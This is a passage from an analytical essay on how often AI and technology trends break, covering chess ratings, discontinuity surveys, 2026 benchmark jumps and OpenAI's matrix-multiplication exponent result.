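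Money is also a limit. Rahman and colleagues estimated that 10^23 operations cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more at late 2023 prices. Chips now deliver about three times as much compute per dollar, so ten times Grok 4's compute would cost at least $3 billion. Cottier and Rahman's *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (2024) found that costs for the largest models were growing about 2.8-fold a year, and Epoch AI now puts the growth at 3.5-fold. The world's supply of AI computing power grew only 2.6-fold in the latest year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If supply keeps growing at that rate and the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, the share of the world's AI computing power that each run uses will nearly double every year.

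So cheap tenfold leaps are no longer possible for the largest language models, and expensive ones are easier to predict, because a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build and Epoch AI tracks construction through satellite images and permits. Forecasts of compute have improved too. In April 2024 Rahman and colleagues wrote that if growth continued at fourfold a year, the top models would pass 10^26 operations that year. The first model known to have passed that threshold, Grok 3, came out in February 2025. Epoch AI projects that about 30 models will have passed it by the start of 2027, so a lead in compute should also be shorter than AlphaGo Zero's.

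Smaller fields still have plenty of room to increase compute. AlphaFold 3 used about 4 × 10^22 operations in 2024, some 12,000 times less than Grok 4, and Google DeepMind's 2025 weather model FGN used about a quarter of AlphaFold 3's total. Ten times AlphaFold 3's compute would cost roughly a million dollars at current prices. But extra compute helps only where a shortage of compute is what limits progress. A tenfold larger run would probably achieve little for RNA structures, because the networks have few solved examples to learn from.

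## How often trends break, in AI and elsewhere

AlexNet, AlphaGo and the other four events became famous because they looked sudden, so they can't be used to estimate how often AI trends break. A forecaster also needs data on AI trends that drew less attention and on how often technology in general advances suddenly.

### Chess

The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) plays chess programs against each other on standard computers and rates them from thousands of games. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* examined SSDF's year-end ratings from 1984 to 2018 and found no jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate. Grace's earlier study for MIRI, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), found that the best rating rose fairly smoothly between 1985 and 2007, by about 50 Elo points a year.

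IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The match received heavy press coverage and is the event most people remember from computer chess, but programs were improving at their usual pace when they passed the best human player. Grace's longer record, which includes Deep Blue, is smooth on the scale of years from the 1960s to about 2008.

The one irregularity came in 2008, when the best SSDF rating jumped four years ahead of trend. A new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead just as the SSDF moved some of its programs from old single-core computers to quad-core machines. The new hardware added 120 points to the average program on the list. The trend was 50 points a year, so getting four years ahead took a jump of about 250 points, including the normal gain for that year. Without the 120 points, the lead shrinks to between one and two years. Part of the jump certainly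 came from the program itself, because two other rating lists recorded a large gain for Deep Rybka 3 without changing their computers. Ratings then barely moved until 2013, when Grace's data end.

Whether the trend looks smooth may depend on the scale. In *Singularity Skepticism 3*, a Princeton CITP blog post, the computer scientist Ed Felten considers an alternative rating that grows exponentially whenever Elo grows in a straight line. The two ratings predict the same results, so neither is more correct mathematically. Felten prefers Elo because chess officials chose it, long before this debate, to sort human players into evenly spaced classes. The choice of scale does not affect the number of years, because AI Impacts takes logarithms of exponential trends, which turns the alternative rating back into Elo.

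Felten also expected the line to flatten soon. One researcher had estimated that a player who always chose the best move would be rated about 3,600, and the best programs were already at 3,400 to 3,500. Chess ratings, like scores in the protein contest, have a ceiling, so a program near it has little room for a large jump.

### Six areas of algorithms

Chess was one of several fields in Grace's 2013 study, which looked at how fast algorithms improve in six areas.

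| Area | Progress up to 2013 |
|---|---|
| Satisfiability (deciding whether a set of yes-or-no conditions can all hold) | 5–15% a year in competitions |
| Games | chess about 50 Elo points a year, Go about one stone a year |
| Factoring large numbers | record grew by about 5.5 digits a year for two decades |
| Physics simulation | large gains, about half of them from faster hardware |
| Operations research (planning and scheduling) | some programs doubled in speed every year |
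| Machine learning | shrinking gains in percentage accuracy, with recent faster progress in some vision tasks |

Grace concluded that improvements tended to be incremental and formed a relatively smooth curve on the scale of years. Better algorithms contributed 50% to 100% as much as better hardware.

Progress was much less even than the averages. In the satisfiability competitions, the time needed for the easier random problems fell by 6% a year between 2007 and 2009 and by 31% a year between 2009 and 2011. Gains on single problems were sometimes much larger. One that no program had finished within 3,000 seconds in 1994 took a hundredth of a second in 1996. That example comes from João Marques-Silva, who picked his problems to show how fast the field was moving, so they are not typical. But they illustrate on a small scale Gwern's point about language models, that a smooth total can consist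 of many abrupt gains.

Grace warned that people mostly report on algorithms that are improving quickly, and gave more weight to competitions than to comparisons made afterwards. Any such bias probably makes progress look faster than it was, but its effect on how smooth progress looks is less clear.

Two of the six events happened in areas that Grace's study covered. The study appeared a year after AlexNet and noted the recent speed-up in vision. For Go, it reported that programs had improved by a steady one stone a year for three decades. Programs had reached about 5.5 dan on Nick Wedd's scale in March 2012, and at that rate they would have reached 9 dan in September 2015, six months before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Somebody who trusted Grace's long-run average and ignored the plateau after 2012 would have predicted the timing well without knowing anything about neural networks.

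### Counting discontinuities in technology

AI Impacts' investigation is best known for identifying ten events as robust discontinuities of at least a century, but its other counts better show how common leaps are. Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had one of a century or more. Twelve trends, or 32%, had a jump that was both large and robust. On average, a trend had one large robust discontinuity per thousand years of records, and about 1.4% of new data points were such discontinuities.

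Leaps were much more common in some kinds of measurement than in others:

| Kind of measurement | Example | Trends | With a jump of 10 years or more | With a jump of 100 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature of a product | ship size | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| Basic physical quantity | light intensity | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| How well a product does its job | cotton cleaned per worker per day | 6 | 2 | 0 |
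| Other | books produced in a century | 8 | 1 | 1 |

A single builder can make a ship or a tower enormous for its own sake, without making it more useful. Leaping ahead on a measure of how well something does its job is harder, because many people are already trying to improve it. AI benchmarks are closest to this third group, in which AI Impacts found no jump equal to a century of progress at the earlier rate. That is weak evidence, because the group has only six members. The two AI trends in the whole collection, chess ratings and ImageNet errors, had no jump of even ten years.

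AI Impacts researchers looked for inventions with a reputation for suddenness, such as the cotton gin, asked other people for suggestions, and then searched for data. This method favors trends with jumps, so they treat the 32% as a loose upper limit on how often technological trends in general have large robust jumps. However, they followed some trends for only a short period and may have missed jumps outside it, which would bias the figure downward.

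Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who suggested some of the cases, ran into the same problem. His *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* examines the *Great Eastern* and the record for travelling around the world. He warned that somebody had told him about the ship because it was surprising, so it was weak evidence of how common such leaps are. He thought going through a general list of technologies might work better.

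He later tried this with 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology. For most of them he read the encyclopedia entry and judged whether progress had ever jumped. He concluded that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, which is 24% of the list.

This sample is better because the Wikipedia editors were not looking for leaps, but it still isn't random. A history of technology is more likely to include an invention that appeared suddenly than one that developed over a century. Sempere also relied on his own judgement instead of data, and suspected that his interest in discontinuities made him see too many. AI Impacts had already studied eight of his 50 technologies. He had marked seven of the eight as likely big discontinuities, and AI Impacts had confirmed three, all large and robust. Sempere guessed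 that about a third of his 12 would pass a test that strict, which would leave four out of 50, or 8%.

### What the counts imply for AI

The two surveys suggest that between 8% and 32% of technologies have had a leap worth a century of progress, and the true figure is probably nearer the low end. Sempere also estimated that, among technologies that had a big leap, the first came on average 88 years after 1750, or after the technology began if that was later. That is roughly a 1% chance each year. For AI, he raised his estimates to a 30% chance of a large robust discontinuity and, if there is going to be one, a 2% chance each year. He admitted that he had no principled way of making this adjustment.

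The estimate also depends on what counts as one trend. If AI is a single trend, the chance of a large robust jump in any given year is well under 1%. But AI consists of hundreds of measured quantities. At AI Impacts' average rate of one jump per thousand years per trend, somebody who follows 100 trends should expect about one every decade, and people will hear about the trend that jumped and not about the other 99.

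AI Impacts also left out jumps of less than ten years, and most jumps in AI have been that small. The surveys are reasonable evidence that jumps equal to a century of progress are rare, but estimating how often AI jumps ahead by three years requires looking at AI's own history.

### AI measurements from 2024 to 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at breaking into software that the company at first gave it only to selected organisations, to help them secure their systems. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. The index had been rising in a straight line since early 2025, and Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

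These benchmarks mostly measure how well a model can exploit a flaw it has been told about. On several of them both models scored close to the maximum, so the gap became clear only with newer and harder tests. Epoch AI could not say how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but the companies had also started searching much harder, with up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, tried the model, it found one minor flaw.

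Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model separately, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. *Claude Mythos #3*, a newsletter article, argues that Mythos was on trend given its size and the time that had passed, and that the break in trend was developers' renewed ability to build larger models effectively. Christiano's guess about Go and spending rests on the same distinction.

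The seven-month jump is much smaller than those in AI Impacts' collection, and the trend it broke was little more than a year old. Even so, it led Anthropic to hold back a product, and organisations that had planned their defences around the old trend had seven months less to prepare than they expected.

METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, estimated a change of slope instead. In November 2026 it published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, based partly on internal data. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Others can't easily check the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. The assessment also covers only one company,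 and only tasks with a clear definition of success.

AI Impacts' formula would be slow to detect a change like this. A doubled pace puts the models one more year ahead of the old trend each year. If the pace doubled in October 2025 and stayed there, the models would be about a year ahead by November 2026, but not ten years ahead until 2035.

An apparent change of slope can also come from adding up steady trends that grow at different rates. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026) reports that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year, and Anthropic about 10-fold. If one company starts with revenue of 90 and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another starts with 10 and grows 10-fold, their total grows 4.2-fold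 in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, though neither company's growth rate changes. The article leaves open whether Anthropic can keep up its pace once it makes up most of the total.

The fastest rise of 2026 is the hardest to convert into years of progress. The ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, in March. People could solve all of its environments, but the leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, so changing the setup raised its score by almost 30 points.

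This test had no earlier trend to break, and a starting score near zero makes any later score look extremely early. Benchmark designers also choose tasks that current models fail, because a test that models already pass is of little use. Scores on new benchmarks therefore tend to start near zero, then rise steeply on those that models eventually master. This is another selection effect, and it makes AI progress look more abrupt on new tests than on old ones such as chess.

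### The exponent of matrix multiplication

One series that broke in 2026 has a record long enough for a proper calculation. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying two of them is one of the most common operations in computing. The schoolbook method takes about n³ multiplications for two n-by-n matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Splitting large matrices into blocks and applying his method at every level reduces the total to about n^2.81.

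Mathematicians have tried ever since to lower the power of n. The lowest power that any method can get arbitrarily close to is called the exponent of matrix multiplication. Doubling n multiplies the work by eight at an exponent of 3, and by less than five at 2.25. The exponent can't be below 2, because the answer alone has n² entries. Many researchers expected it to be exactly 2.

| Date | Best known upper limit on the exponent | Who |
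|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 2.81 | Strassen |
| 1980s | 2.479 | Strassen, with the "laser method" |
| 1990 | 2.3755 | Coppersmith and Winograd |
| 2023 | 2.371866 | Duan and colleagues |
| 2024 | 2.371552 | Vassilevska Williams and colleagues |
| 2025 | 2.371339 | Alman and colleagues |
| August 2026 | 2.371177 | Google DeepMind and university researchers |
| Late September 2026 | 2.258 | OpenAI |
| 2 October 2026 | 2.25 | OpenAI |

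The table leaves out several smaller records. Its main sources are Li (2026), *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent*; Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, which set the August record; and Maier (2026), *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, which gives the dates of OpenAI's results.

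Between 1990 and August 2026 the limit fell by 2.3755 − 2.371177 = 0.0043, or 0.00012 a year. OpenAI's result lowered it by another 2.371177 − 2.25 = 0.1212, only weeks after the last record:

0.1212 ÷ 0.00012 = about 1,000 years

If progress is measured by the remaining distance to 2, the figure is about 1,200 years on a logarithmic scale and 1,500 on a reciprocal one. The choice of scale mattered a lot for AlphaFold 2, but it hardly matters here, and the choice of baseline matters more.

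| Years used for the prior trend | Fall in the exponent per year | Lead of the 9/4 result |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 to 1990 | 0.021 | 30 years behind |
| 1969 to August 2026 | 0.0077 | 16 years ahead |
| 1990 to August 2026 | 0.00012 | about 1,000 years ahead |
| 2023 to August 2026 | 0.00023 | about 530 years ahead |

The relevant prior trend began in 1990, because the pace of the first two decades, which would have brought mathematicians to 9/4 in 1996, had ended long before 2026. Nine papers improved the record over those 36 years, but progress was nearly flat, and no reasonable extension of the trend reaches 9/4. The image generator GLIDE also followed a nearly flat stretch, but one of only nine months. By AI Impacts' standards, the result is a large and robust discontinuity, which none of the six famous events is when measured by what the systems could do.

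Specialists knew that the old approach was nearly exhausted. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) described the latest record as the end of the line for a method researchers had used for decades. Li cites a 2015 proof that even a broad generalisation of that method, applied to Coppersmith and Winograd's construction, could not lower the limit below 2.3078. Researchers kept refining it anyway. Dupont and colleagues enlarged the calculation behind the 2025 record from about 25,000 adjustable numbers to 7 million, then improved their procedure with AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system in which AI models write and revise programs. Even with this help, they lowered the limit by only 0.00016, little more than a year's progress at the old rate.

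OpenAI's gain came from a different idea, which Li explains by going back to Strassen's work in the 1980s. The laser method starts from a formula that computes many small matrix products at once with few multiplications. The small products share some of their entries, and the label of a shared entry may be a row number in one product and a column number in another. This mismatch is an obstacle to joining the small products into one big product, which would be far more useful. Strassen discarded most of the small products so that the rest no longer overlapped. Li's "untwisting lemma", distilled from OpenAI's papers, shows that small products of the same shape can be joined, and that the extra computation this requires becomes negligible as the matrices grow.

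Applying the lemma to Strassen's own example gives

exponent ≤ 3 × log(q + 1) ÷ log(2q)

where q is a whole number that sets the size of the small products. With q = 3 the limit is 2.322, compared with the 2.479 that Strassen got from the same example. A single new step, applied to a formula from the 1980s, therefore beats every record set before OpenAI's, by about 400 years of progress at the old rate. OpenAI reached 2.258 and then 9/4 by starting from better formulas.

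This counts against the view that a slightly worse version of an invention comes first. A worse version was possible, and it would have been a sensation at any time after 1990, but nobody found it. Li describes the proof of the key step as an asymmetric use of Strassen's own method, and a similar argument appears in Coppersmith and Winograd's 1990 paper. Neglect, the explanation Christiano's theory would suggest, does not seem to account for the jump, because this was one of the best-known open problems in theoretical computer science. Still, few people may have worked on it seriously.

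Other mathematicians soon proved the result again. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a review of OpenAI's October release, notes that the original 13-page argument proved that fast methods exist but did not construct one. Shpilka's *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026) gave one by the end of October. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (2026), by Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, simplified the proof and extended it from the complex numbers to every number system that allows addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) showed that the ingredients of this kind of proof cannot give an exponent below 9/4.

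On 24 November OpenAI published a proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4, so no method can do better. According to Maier, OpenAI also wrote the result in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The series ends at 9/4, and the last 0.12 of its fall came within weeks.

There was no jump in the speed at which real computers multiply matrices. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026), which constructs another explicit method, calls it "galactic", meaning that its fixed overhead is so large that it would be faster only for matrices far larger than any computer could hold. Similarly, the first Atlantic telegraph was centuries ahead of the trend for short messages but slower than a ship for long ones.

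The exponent measures progress in mathematics made with AI, not the ability of any AI system, so its jump can't show whether OpenAI's models improved at mathematics suddenly or steadily. A steady improvement could have produced the same graph. Models don't affect a record like this one while they are weaker than the specialists, and the first model to surpass them may find a step that they had missed for decades, much as the first aircraft able to cross the Atlantic added 16 years of gains in speed to the record at once. The case also adds nothing to the estimate of how often trends break, because people looked at this series after it had jumped. A fair count would have to include all the other mathematical records that AI systems worked on in 2026 but did not improve.
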